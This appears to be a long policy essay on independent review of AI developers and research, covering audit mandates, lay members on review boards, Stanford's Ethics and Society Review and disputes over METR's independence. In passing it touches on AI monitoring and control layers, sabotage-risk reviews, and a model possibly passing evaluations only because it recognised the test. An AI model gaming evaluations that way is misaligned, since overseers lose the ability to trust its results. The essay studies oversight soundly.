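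| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators work inside companies |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closest to requiring independent evaluation. Developers can sign it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act, and those who don't sign must show this some other way. Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk" agree to have qualified independent evaluators test those models. They may skip this if the model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a suitable reference model, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty. The second exception is reasonable while evaluators are scarce, but it gives companies little reason to help the profession grow. A public accreditation list would make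 the exception much harder to abuse, because a company could no longer decide for itself that nobody was qualified.

California and New York require less. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Its predecessor, SB 1047, would have required annual independent audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York's RAISE Act has a similar disclosure rule. Schwab objects that a developer can comply with it by hiring either rigorous evaluators or "cursory tick-box consultants", and need not send the results to a regulator. She proposes that an independent body accredit assessors, using criteria that the state office created by the act could develop. She also proposes that confidentiality agreements never keep findings from regulators.

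The White House has relied on promises. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for four layers of control: companies monitor their models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it again, and an independent board committee oversees everyone. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

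In early December the companies agreed that each would set up its own safety-monitoring team and engage an outside auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Oddly, the companies are to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for setting minimum standards for the controls those auditors are supposed to assess.

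The accord doesn't define who may serve as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could therefore keep the same promise with reviews of very different quality. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from stricter rules, but the omission is real and allows reviewer shopping. A company could hire a firm that had helped design its controls, agree on a narrow scope and truthfully announce that it had an external auditor.

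Some of the missing standards may come from the industry. Discussion of an industry standards body has followed a July 2026 essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and the accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Developers know the technology best, so their involvement is hard to avoid. But a body they controlled would let the reviewed organisations set the standards they are reviewed against, which is why Brundage and colleagues want outsiders on the overseer's board.

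The bills in Congress would go further than the accord. An earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, paired federal rules with a three-year block on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, turned one part of that draft into the original FRONTIER Act, which would require large developers to undergo independent audits, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The sponsors presented the bill as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

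Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares FRONTIER with two newer proposals, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. FRONTIER and MONITOR both rely on independent verification organisations. MONITOR would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model, whereas FRONTIER sets no binding federal safety standards, so its verifiers would have to take their standards from elsewhere.

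The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models against government standards before internal as well as external use. That would answer the objection that a company can send its evaluators away. Hashim and colleagues consider the Act the strongest of the three, and it is the only one with a Republican backer, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. If AI advances as fast as Amodei describes, the systems he worries about could exist well before the evaluators arrive.

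### New York City's experiment with mandatory audits

New York City already requires audits of some AI tools used in hiring and promotion. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use automated tools to help make these decisions. Each tool must have had an independent bias audit within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants about the tool.

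The audit's main measure is the impact ratio, the rate at which the tool selects one group divided by the rate for the group it selects most often. If a tool advances 50% of male applicants and 40% of female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. American employment lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but doesn't require them to stop using a tool that has a low one.

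*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the law was producing audits that an applicant could find. Student investigators, 155 in all, searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 (under 5%) and notices to applicants from 13.

These numbers may not reflect mass disobedience, because the law applies only if a tool plays a large enough part in the decision, and the employer makes that judgement itself. An employer that posts nothing may be breaking the law, may use no such tool, or may have decided that its tool doesn't count. Outsiders can't tell which, and the researchers coined the term "null compliance" for this situation. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. That could be because the tools were fair, or because employers with bad results dropped the tool or concluded that the law didn't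 cover them. In the second case, the published audits resemble those of a company that consults three reviewers and publishes only the favourable results.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints, which were never likely to work well because rejected applicants usually don't know that software played a part. It received only two complaints about these tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the auditors made test calls to the city's helpline, operators misdirected three-quarters of them.

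Defenders of mandates can reply that Local Law 144 left out most of what they ask for. It doesn't require auditors to be accredited, and nobody inspects them. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found wide disagreement about who counted as a legitimate auditor. They also found that some auditors had trouble getting data. On this view, the results are roughly what one would expect from a mandate without an overseer.

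Supporters can also say that frontier AI is easier to police than hiring software. New York has a vast number of employers, and no one has a list of those that use such software. A law on frontier AI can define which developers it covers by measurable thresholds, as SB 53 does with computing power and revenue. The list of covered developers would be short, and a developer would probably know that it was training a frontier model.

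The reply about scope is convincing, but the one about design is less so, because the weaknesses of Local Law 144 came partly from politics. Groves and colleagues report that industry lobbying helped narrow the definition of the tools the law covers. AI companies have far more money for lobbying than the makers of hiring software, and Congress could pass an audit requirement and still leave out the inspector.

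## The case for lay members and people affected

Suppose an auditor reports that a chatbot for people with depression gives a dangerous answer to one suicidal user in 10,000, and that it helps many people who have no therapist. Even if both findings are correct, someone still has to decide whether the help justifies the harm and the company should offer the chatbot. Training in psychiatry or machine learning doesn't settle that. Those who want lay members on review bodies conclude that deciding which risks are acceptable is a moral judgement, which experts can inform but lack the standing to make alone.

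The case for lay members needs more support, because a retired teacher whom a hospital invites onto its board has no more mandate from the patients than an expert does. If standing matters most, an elected legislature has a better claim than any committee. It could set a maximum rate of dangerous answers and leave experts to measure the actual rate. But legislatures can't do this for every study or model, so they write general rules and someone else has to apply them. Supporters give three reasons why lay people should share that work: fairness, knowledge and resistance to groupthink. They often treat these as one argument, although each reason calls for different people.

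### Who should have a seat

Fairness requires that people who bear a risk have some say over it, especially when others get most of the benefit. Unlike volunteers in a drug trial, many people affected by an AI system can't refuse it, because an employer, school or hospital chose it for them. *Charting a safer path for AI*, from the UVA School of Data Science, describes a workshop where panelists argued that the risks of AI often fall hardest on those with the least power, such as workers in Kenya who moderate traumatic content. By this fairness argument, a seat on the review body should go to those workers or someone they choose, and a local lawyer with no ties to the company would not qualify.

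Some medical researchers involve lay people before there is a plan to review. In community-based participatory research, lay people help choose the questions, run the study and share the results. *Institutional review board challenges related to community-based participatory research* argues that this gives them a far deeper form of informed consent than usual. Their involvement also makes them partly responsible for the project, so someone else should still review it.

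People at risk may also know things that experts don't. A former patient might know what people actually type into a chatbot during a crisis. Doctors can know too much to read a consent form as a patient would. In an interview for *Institutional Review Board Community Members*, one IRB chair told Klitzman it was very hard for them to imagine being someone with a sixth-grade education trying to make sense of a consent form. To fill this gap, a member needs the relevant experience, whether or not anyone chose them as a representative.

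Lay people may also judge risks differently. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* cites a study in which healthy people rated typical research risks higher than they would be rated under federal regulations. The review treats this as some evidence that non-scientists add something. Whether it is depends on why the ratings differed. An expert should correct lay people who overestimate how often a procedure goes wrong, but has no grounds to correct those who know the odds and mind the harm more.

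The groupthink argument is that people with the same training tend to miss the same things. In the earlier calculation, a strict reviewer passes 76 safe systems and 4 unsafe ones. A second expert with the same training might pass the same four. A much less skilled reviewer with different blind spots might catch one of them without rejecting any safe system, which would reduce the share of passed systems that are unsafe from 5% to just under 4%. Almost any outsider could do this, including an engineer from another field, if they are willing to speak up.

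### What the rules require

In the US, section 46.107 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *IRB membership* (2020), governs who sits on an IRB. Canada's equivalent is Article 6.4 of the Government of Canada's *TCPS 2* (2022), the national policy on research involving people.

| | United States | Canada |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size | Five members, with varying backgrounds | Five members, including both men and women |
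| Specialists | At least one member whose primary concerns are scientific | At least two with relevant research expertise, one who knows ethics and one who knows the relevant law (the last is mandatory only for biomedical research) |
| Non-scientists | At least one member whose primary concerns are nonscientific | No separate requirement |
| Outsiders | At least one member who has no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate family member affiliated with it | At least one community member who has no affiliation with the institution |
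| Conflicts of interest | A member with a conflicting interest takes no part in reviewing that project, except to provide information the board requests | Senior administrators may not serve, and the institution's own lawyer or risk manager should not |
| Invited experts | May assist but not vote | May advise but not vote |

The US minimum for lay membership is weak. Klitzman notes that an office of the National Institutes of Health decided that one person could be both the required non-scientist and the required outsider. A hospital can therefore have a lawful board of four of its own scientists and one outsider, whom the others can always outvote. The outsider also needn't know anything about the people in the studies. A board that regularly reviews research on vulnerable people, such as children, must consider adding someone who has experience working with them, but it can decide not to.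 Boards reviewing research on prisoners, however, must include someone who represents them.

Canada also guarantees only one outsider in five, but its policy defines that person's role much more clearly. The community member's primary role is to reflect the participant's perspective. The policy strongly encourages institutions to appoint former research participants, advises against appointing people whose main work is research or law, and calls for more community members as a board grows. It also advises that each member fill only one of the required seats. A board's quorum must meet the minimum membership requirements, so the board can't meet without a community member.

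### How lay members fare

The people who fill these seats are often not really laypeople. Klitzman interviewed 46 IRB chairs, administrators and members at 34 American institutions between 2007 and 2009, and found that boards tended to recruit by word of mouth. Their "community members" included a medical malpractice lawyer and a retired director of research. One woman had been her board's administrator and later its chair, then stayed on as a community member while managing the office of a research company whose studies the board reviewed.

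In *Community Member's Perspective*, Butcher (2020) explains how he came to represent the public on the board of Ochsner, a health system in Louisiana. He had been a research scientist for more than 50 years, had worked at Ochsner and had submitted proposals to its board. His own doctor, who headed the board, discussed the role with him before he joined. Butcher regards his scientific background as an advantage, and it surely is one for judging a study of drug resistance. But he meets none of the three needs well, except perhaps that he no longer has a career to protect.

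Members who lack scientific training often find the role uncomfortable. In a survey by Sengupta and Lo, which Klitzman summarises, 88% of 32 non-scientist or unaffiliated members had at times felt intimidated and disrespected by their board's scientists, and 78% wanted more education for the role, even though 72% had advanced degrees. The members had served for more than eight years on average, and Sengupta described their experiences as generally positive in *IRBs' lay members want more education, respect*. The survey may understate the problem because it would have missed any members whom the scientists had driven off the board.

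Training might help, but most boards in Klitzman's interviews gave community members little or none. One member recalled the instruction as "Just do what everyone else is doing". Only one of the members Klitzman recruited was a non-scientist, and he heard mostly from the people who run boards. They have little reason to exaggerate their own neglect, which makes their admissions about training more convincing.

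Lay members are not always intimidated, however. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* contrasts these accounts from academic medical centres with a survey of 28 non-scientists on the 14 boards of the National Institutes of Health. They said that they contributed actively and that other members listened to them. The contrast suggests that whether lay members feel intimidated depends largely on how the board treats them, though members who feel listened to may still have little effect on its decisions.

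Observing meetings avoids some of the problems of asking people how they feel. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, recorded 17 meetings at large medical research centres. Community members seldom served as the primary reviewer, who leads the discussion of a study, and they were less active than others when they served as second or third reviewer. They played a markedly greater role than other members on studies the board had not assigned to them, mostly by questioning what the consent form told participants. When they did review a study, they paid more attention to confidentiality. They offered a non-scientist's view of the study more than they represented any community.

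Candilis, Lidz and colleagues (2012), in *The Silent Majority*, studied board meetings at eight leading medical centres and found that the chair and primary reviewers contributed substantially, while other members contributed little, whether or not they were lay members. They suggest that smaller boards might do the same work just as well. That could be true of the scientific review, but boards would probably first cut the seats the law doesn't require, including any second or third lay member. Boards could instead make lay members primary reviewers more often. One chair told Klitzman that his board sometimes did this because it preferred not to give the role to a physician or scientist.

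This evidence modestly supports the argument from knowledge, since lay members notice problems with consent forms and privacy. It gives much less support to the argument from fairness. Klitzman's interviewees disagreed about whether community members should represent anyone. One board asked an American Indian representative to help with a review, then found that this person knew little about research in Indian communities. One chair was pleased that clergy on the board had praised studies at their churches and helped recruit subjects, which is close to the opposite of representing the people at risk.

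The number of lay members probably matters too, because one lay person among a dozen scientists has to be unusually brave to hold up a study that everyone else wants to approve. Recent World Health Organization guidance calls for enough lay members to influence decisions, according to *Decision Letters from a Kyrgyz Research Ethics Committee (2018–2022)*. In *Beyond a seat at the table*, Sharma and colleagues (2026) say that institutions often include people with lived experience in mental health research in a tokenistic way.

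### The death of Ellen Roche

The best argument for expertise is that only people who know where to look will notice some dangers. In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, volunteered for an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. The researchers had her inhale hexamethonium, an old blood pressure drug, to learn how healthy lungs protect themselves. Her lungs failed and she died about a month after entering the study.

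Articles from the 1950s had warned that hexamethonium could damage the lungs. The lead researcher, Alkis Togias, had searched for adverse effects, but apparently in only a few places. According to Testing Treatments' *Could checking the evidence first have prevented a death?*, one was PubMed, the main medical database, which then went back only to 1966. Later publications cited the older articles, so a good toxicologist or medical librarian would probably have found them, but a lay member almost certainly would not have.

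But Hopkins, which received more federal research money than any other university, had plenty of experts, and its board still approved the study. Begley reports in *Dying For Science* that federal investigators faulted the board for never asking for data on the safety of inhaled hexamethonium in people. The drug Togias used was labeled for laboratory use only. According to *Hospital halts research after volunteer's death*, Hopkins's own committee concluded that the board should have had him get an opinion from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which no longer listed the drug as approved.

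A lay member could have asked whether anyone had inhaled hexamethonium before and what had happened to them. The consent form made that question less likely because it called the drug a "medication" and didn't mention that it lacked FDA approval or that it might damage the lungs. According to Relias Media's *Consent form blamed in fatality at Johns Hopkins*, the Hopkins committee said that the board should not have approved the form. Lay members do their best work on consent forms, but even a careful lay reader can't easily spot a missing warning about a danger nobody has mentioned.

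Asking for human data would not have been enough either. Togias's main evidence that people could safely inhale the drug was a 1978 study at the University of California, San Francisco. After Roche's death, the university disclosed that two volunteers in that study had become ill, one seriously, and that the researchers had not reported the illnesses, according to California Healthline's *UCSF 1978 Study Didn't Report Outcomes*. A board that asked about earlier volunteers would have been falsely reassured, and only the 1950s literature would have contradicted the study.

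The case is therefore strong evidence that a review body needs someone who can search for evidence independently of the researcher. It is weaker evidence against lay members, because nothing suggests that they took the place of a toxicologist or talked the board out of a search. The same division of labour between lay members and experts makes sense for AI. Patients can help decide how many dangerous answers are too many, but they can't tell whether a model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

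### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Even a medical ethics board with well-chosen members will rarely consider how AI research affects society. Under US regulations, these institutional review boards (IRBs) are not supposed to weigh the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study. Many AI projects also involve no human subjects, so IRBs often decline to review them. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, the Stanford computer scientist Michael Bernstein recalls that his colleague Debra Satz, a philosopher, pointed out this gap in an email about a rejected grant proposal, and that he developed her remark into a plan.

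The result was the Ethics and Society Review (ESR). *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes the review after its first year. The review has power because Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which funds AI research across the university, doesn't release a grant until the researchers have completed it.

Applicants submit a statement with their proposal that describes its risks to society, to groups within society and to the rest of the world. They must also give principles for reducing those risks and explain how their research design applies those principles. The founders added this requirement because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely. HAI first decides, on merit, which proposals it wants to fund. At least two panelists then read each selected proposal, one from its broad field and one with a complementary perspective,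 and privately rate their concern from 1 to 5. The panel meets to discuss the most worrying proposals, and its chairs work with the researchers until the panel is satisfied. The panel can recommend against funding, but HAI makes the final decision.

In its first year the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, 6 for large grants and 35 for small "seed" grants. The panel asked for a further response from all 6 large projects and 10 of the small ones, and eventually supported every proposal. The ESR is meant to change projects rather than sort them, so whether the projects changed is a better test than how many it approved. Judged by approvals alone, it would look like the indifferent reviewer in the earlier calculation, whose verdict carries no information.

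Some researchers changed their projects after the panel's review. One team was building AI tutors, and the panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present, testing with diverse groups of students and consulting experts on educational equity. Another researcher changed the project's guiding question from wellbeing in buildings to how to protect privacy in them.

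Other changes were slight. A team working on sensors that detect stress at work had to explain how it would stop oppressive employers from misusing them. Its answer covered data protection but not what would happen once someone sold the technology. The panel accepted the team's eventual promise to explain the importance of its privacy features in every paper, though this is unlikely to deter an employer who wants to monitor staff.

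In a survey, 58% of respondents said that the ESR had influenced the design of their project. But in interviews with 16 researchers, only four could name a concrete change, while six others were at an early stage and expected to be influenced later. That gap and the lack of responses from a third of the projects are good reasons to discount the 58%. The people who built the ESR also ran the study, though they had outsiders conduct the interviews. Of the survey respondents, 73% thought the review made public criticism of their project less likely, perhaps because the projects had improved or because the researchers liked having a review to point to.

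By November 2024 the ESR had reviewed more than 160 proposals, covering over $67 million in research funds, according to a letter from its organisers published by Stanford HAI (2024). The most common risks were bias (80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). In one case, researchers were developing an algorithm to predict which new chemicals are toxic and realised that someone could use it to design poisons. The panel pressed them for stronger safeguards than they had proposed. The researchers consulted policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and came back to the ESR, which began developing a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine. This is encouraging, but the letter doesn't measure harms avoided or update the figures on how many projects changed.

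The ESR is a broader panel of experts rather than an example of lay review. Its first panelists were all Stanford faculty, from departments including anthropology, philosophy and computer science. An IRB with the same membership would have broken the federal rule that requires an unaffiliated member. Bernstein and colleagues describe adding community stakeholders as an obvious next step. Three years later, the letter still described the panelists as experts from various disciplines, even though the panel had flagged the exclusion of affected communities in 26% of projects.

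The panel's makeup may affect what it can do. One medical researcher complained that the panel raised issues without helping to decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its harms. Lay members supposedly have better standing to make that judgement. A more varied panel might not agree on an answer, but the people at risk would at least have had a part in the decision.

### Separating the two jobs

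A mixed design gives the factual and moral questions to different people. A National Academies committee proposed that separate bodies review a study's science and its financial conflicts of interest and send their findings to an ethics board. The board could then concentrate on the ethical issues, and institutions should actively recruit members of the public to serve on it. In Roche's case, the scientific body would have been responsible for finding the 1950s articles, and the ethics board would have asked whether learning about a reflex justified the danger to healthy volunteers.

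This is probably the best way to combine the two kinds of knowledge, but it leaves the lay members dependent on what the experts tell them. The Hopkins board trusted an experienced researcher too much, and a lay board could make the same mistake with a scientific panel. Letting the ethics board send questions back or hire its own expert would help. American IRBs can already invite outside experts, but just over half of those in a national survey used them, and infrequently, according to *Institutional Review Board Use of Outside Experts* (2022). Few sought help from a community advisory board.

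Separate lay panels also need people with time to serve. *Exploring the potential role of community engagement* describes how a university tried to have community reviewers assess 53 research grant proposals. The organisers approached 40 people directly and 27 agreed. Most of those who declined said they were too busy. In total, 22 reviewers assessed 42 of the proposals. Ten of the other 11 went unreviewed because people who had agreed to review them didn't finish. Reviewing an AI company's risk report would be far more work for a volunteer than reviewing a single grant proposal.

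The people affected by AI are also harder to identify. A hospital can find former patients, but a widely used model may affect people in every country, including many who never use it. Companies' experiments with outside panels, such as Meta's Oversight Board and Google's 2019 AI council, relied mainly on prominent professionals, so they are not evidence of how well ordinary users would serve on one.

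Nobody seems to have tested whether lay members make research safer. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* found that 147 of 198 papers on ethics review assessed administrative processes, while only seven studied research participants. Commercial boards are even harder to study. In *When IRBs Say No to Participating*, Klitzman reports that only 7 of 30 commercial boards that review multi-site studies agreed to take part in any way, and that the four largest refused.

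To test whether lay members catch flaws that scientists miss, researchers could send the same proposals, some with planted flaws, to boards that differ only in how many lay members they have. They would need a lot of boards, because IRBs often disagree about identical proposals anyway. The experiment couldn't show whether a board had judged correctly how much risk is acceptable, because the researchers would already need to know the right answer.

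## The case that review mainly serves the reviewed and the reviewers

Supporters of embedded evaluators, accredited auditors and lay members disagree about how to build a review body, but all assume that a well-built one is worth having. Sceptics doubt that. Some think review is too weak to change much and mainly makes the reviewed organisation look respectable. Others think review bodies have too much power and delay work that would do more good than harm. The same board can have both faults. For example, it might fail to notice that a drug is lethal, yet spend weeks on the wording of a form.

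### Review as reassurance

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, tried to explain why auditing had spread from British company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Auditors could rarely inspect all the work, so they checked the organisation's own system for checking it. An auditor might confirm that a hospital had a complaints procedure and that staff filled in the forms, without learning much about how nurses treated patients. Power thought that some organisations respond by producing records for the auditor and carry on as before, while in others the staff start to neglect whatever the auditor doesn't count. He also noticed that scandals seldom discredit auditing, because people blame the individual auditor or demand more audits.

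The White House accord on AI fits this description. Of its four layers of control, only the first, in which companies monitor their models, involves looking at what a model does. The other three check the monitoring or oversee the people who do it. This can be reasonable, since no outsider could read everything a company's AI agents do in a day. Inspecting the people who do the checking can also help, as auditors did better when the American accounting overseer could inspect them. Power interpreted the spread of auditing but did not measure how often audits fail, so his book is more useful as a guide to what can go wrong than as evidence that audits are worthless.

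Critics of AI ethics make the harsher charge that companies engage in "ethics-washing," using ethics committees and guidelines to look responsible and delay binding law. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger made this charge in 2019 about a European Commission expert group on AI in which he had served. He wrote that only four of its 52 members were ethicists, and that the "red lines" he had helped draft, for uses of AI that Europe should never allow, became "critical concerns" in the final guidelines. Yet he also considered the guidelines the best in the world at the time. Five years later, the EU's AI Act banned social scoring, one of the uses he had wanted to rule out, so the guidelines at least didn't prevent binding law.

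Goodman and Trehu (2022) describe a similar problem in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*. Without agreed standards, a company can advertise an audit that was too narrow or too vague to find anything.

### The dispute over METR

METR's work at Anthropic is a good test of this complaint, because critics have made specific accusations and METR has disclosed a lot about itself. Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, too small, and too easy to remove.

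He points out that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. Even so, short visits by one or two people have already found weaknesses in AI companies' monitoring. A small team can therefore find problems, but it can't show that there are no others, so his objection about size matters most when METR reports good news.

Anthropic could end the arrangement. METR itself once took care not to be mistaken for a regulator, explaining in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. On this point, Gyges mainly criticizes Amodei for comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but also blames METR for not correcting the comparison.

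The accusation of closeness is more serious. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre, Constellation, that also hosts some of those employees. He notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and he thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rules. The disclosure he quotes doesn't specify how close the ties are, so readers can't tell whether he is right.

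METR replies that it is funded by donations, has taken no funding from AI companies, and can't accept donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. It promises to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and to disclose the rest in its reports. It does accept "significant free tokens" (the units in which companies sell the use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Gyges objects that tokens are worth money. Anthropic itself says that an evaluator shouldn't depend on the company financially or operationally. Whether METR meets that standard depends on how well it could work without the free tokens.

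Some of the donations can also be traced to people with a stake in Anthropic. Gyges points to Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors, he says, are investors in Anthropic. Under its old name, Open Philanthropy, it funded the organisation from which METR split off. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation that Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would reach METR, but concedes he can't prove it. METR also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a supporter. The fund's main backer, Jaan Tallinn, led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. As METR describes it, the ban on donations covers employees but not investors.

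It is less clear what these donors would want from METR. An investor profits from a favourable report, but Tallinn has also publicly called for a pause in AI development, and people who give to METR presumably do so because they are worried about AI.

METR's conduct is better evidence than its donor list. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) was published when Anthropic could still veto publication. The review agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, yet it criticised much of Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had relied heavily on a survey in which none of 16 employees believed that the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. METR pointed out that five of them had first answered that this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers only after someone followed up with them,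 perhaps under pressure. The original answers were already public in another Anthropic document, but METR drew attention to this awkward fact. METR also dropped eight criticisms after Anthropic revised its report, and listed them so that readers could judge for themselves.

In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) went a little further. It disagreed with Anthropic, finding it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Both times, however, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. METR has shown that it will criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public, but not yet that it would publish an overall verdict against the company. That may be because the risk really was low.

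In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) extends the criticism to the twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum, arguing that most of them belong to one small network of funders and staff. One METR board member, for example, was previously a founding adviser at Transluce. These ties matter because the forum's open letter relies partly on having several evaluators at each company, and evaluators who share donors, advisers and training are likely to share blind spots.

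### Review as a burden

Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, wants to abolish institutional review boards (IRBs). In *The Censor's Hand* (2015), he argues that research seldom does serious harm, and that lawsuits, professional standards and researchers' reputations already discourage the worst of it. He says boards predict harm poorly, work without clear rules, needn't follow their own earlier decisions, and give rejected researchers no real appeal. He also argues that they delay or weaken studies that would have saved lives. He compares the system to censorship because researchers need permission before asking a question.

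A case from Johns Hopkins, whose board had approved the study that killed Ellen Roche, shows what he means. Peter Pronovost, a Hopkins doctor, worked with more than 100 intensive care units in Michigan on a short checklist for inserting catheters that included hand washing and cleaning the patient's skin. Bloodstream infections fell by up to two-thirds over 18 months. In 2007 the federal office that oversees research on people decided that Hopkins had been wrong to treat the project as exempt from full review. Data collection stopped until the office changed its position in early 2008, even though doctors don't need a committee's approval for steps like washing their hands.

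Zachary Schrag, a historian at George Mason University, argues more narrowly in *Ethical Imperialism* (2010) that officials wrote the rules with medical experiments in mind, then applied them to interviews and surveys without good evidence of comparable harm and without properly consulting social scientists. Some of the rules fit badly because a historian who interviews a politician may rightly publish something that ends a career, whereas a doctor should never set out to harm a patient. The federal government eventually accepted part of this argument, and its revised rules exclude oral history and journalism.

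The earlier calculation can also show how too much caution does harm. The strict reviewer passed 76 of the 80 safe AI systems and 4 of the 20 unsafe ones. Suppose a more cautious reviewer passes only 40 of the safe systems and 2 of the unsafe ones. The chance that a passed system is unsafe barely falls, from 5% to 4.8%. The public loses 36 useful systems and avoids two unsafe ones, so whether the extra caution is worthwhile depends on how bad those two would have been. It does a lot of damage if they were mediocre chatbots, but is well justified if one of them could have taken over the internet.

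Schneider's argument therefore applies only partly to AI. It suits a chatbot for people with depression, because the chatbot's likely harms resemble those of a medical study. But it applies poorly to the most capable models, since one failure could outweigh decades of benefits, and people who want AI development to slow down don't see delay purely as a drawback. Even in medicine, his claim that research is fairly safe is hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many dangerous studies researchers never propose because they expect a board to reject them.

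### How a reviewer comes to serve the reviewed

Sceptics who think review is too weak usually explain it by capture, but the word covers several mechanisms that leave different traces.

| Mechanism | How it softens a verdict | Sign that would reveal it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence on revenue | The reviewer fears losing a client | Verdicts get harsher when someone else pays | Strong, including experiments |
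| Dependence on access | The reviewer fears being shut out | Critics get less information than friendly reviewers | Good in finance; admissions in AI |
| Shared background and friendship | The reviewer trusts people like themselves | Connected reviewers are kinder than others to similar clients | Fairly good in auditing |
| Job moves | The reviewer hopes to be hired | Reviewers are kinder to their future employers | Mixed |
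| Control of scope | The company keeps the worst problems out of the review | The company advertises more than the reviewer examined | Clear cases, unknown frequency |
| Organised interests | The industry shapes the rules that reviewers apply | Rules follow the industry's requests at the public's expense | Mixed, and hard to prove |

The evidence is strongest on revenue because researchers have run experiments that changed how pollution auditors were chosen and paid, then compared their reports. In AI, Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Apollo Research also generally charges the companies it works for. According to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses payment that depends on the outcome and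 excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Those rules prevent a company from buying a particular verdict, but an evaluator can still hope for another contract.

A reviewer who takes no money from a company may still depend on it for access. Stock analysts once did, because company managers could choose whom to brief. *Favorable versus Unfavorable Recommendations* (Chen and Matsumoto, 2006) found that analysts who recommended a company's shares then became better at forecasting its profits than less positive analysts, presumably because managers told them more. The advantage disappeared after a rule in 2000 barred companies from briefing favoured analysts privately. This supports giving AI evaluators a legal right of access, so that companies can't use access as a reward. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations with AI companies affected some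 of its judgement calls.

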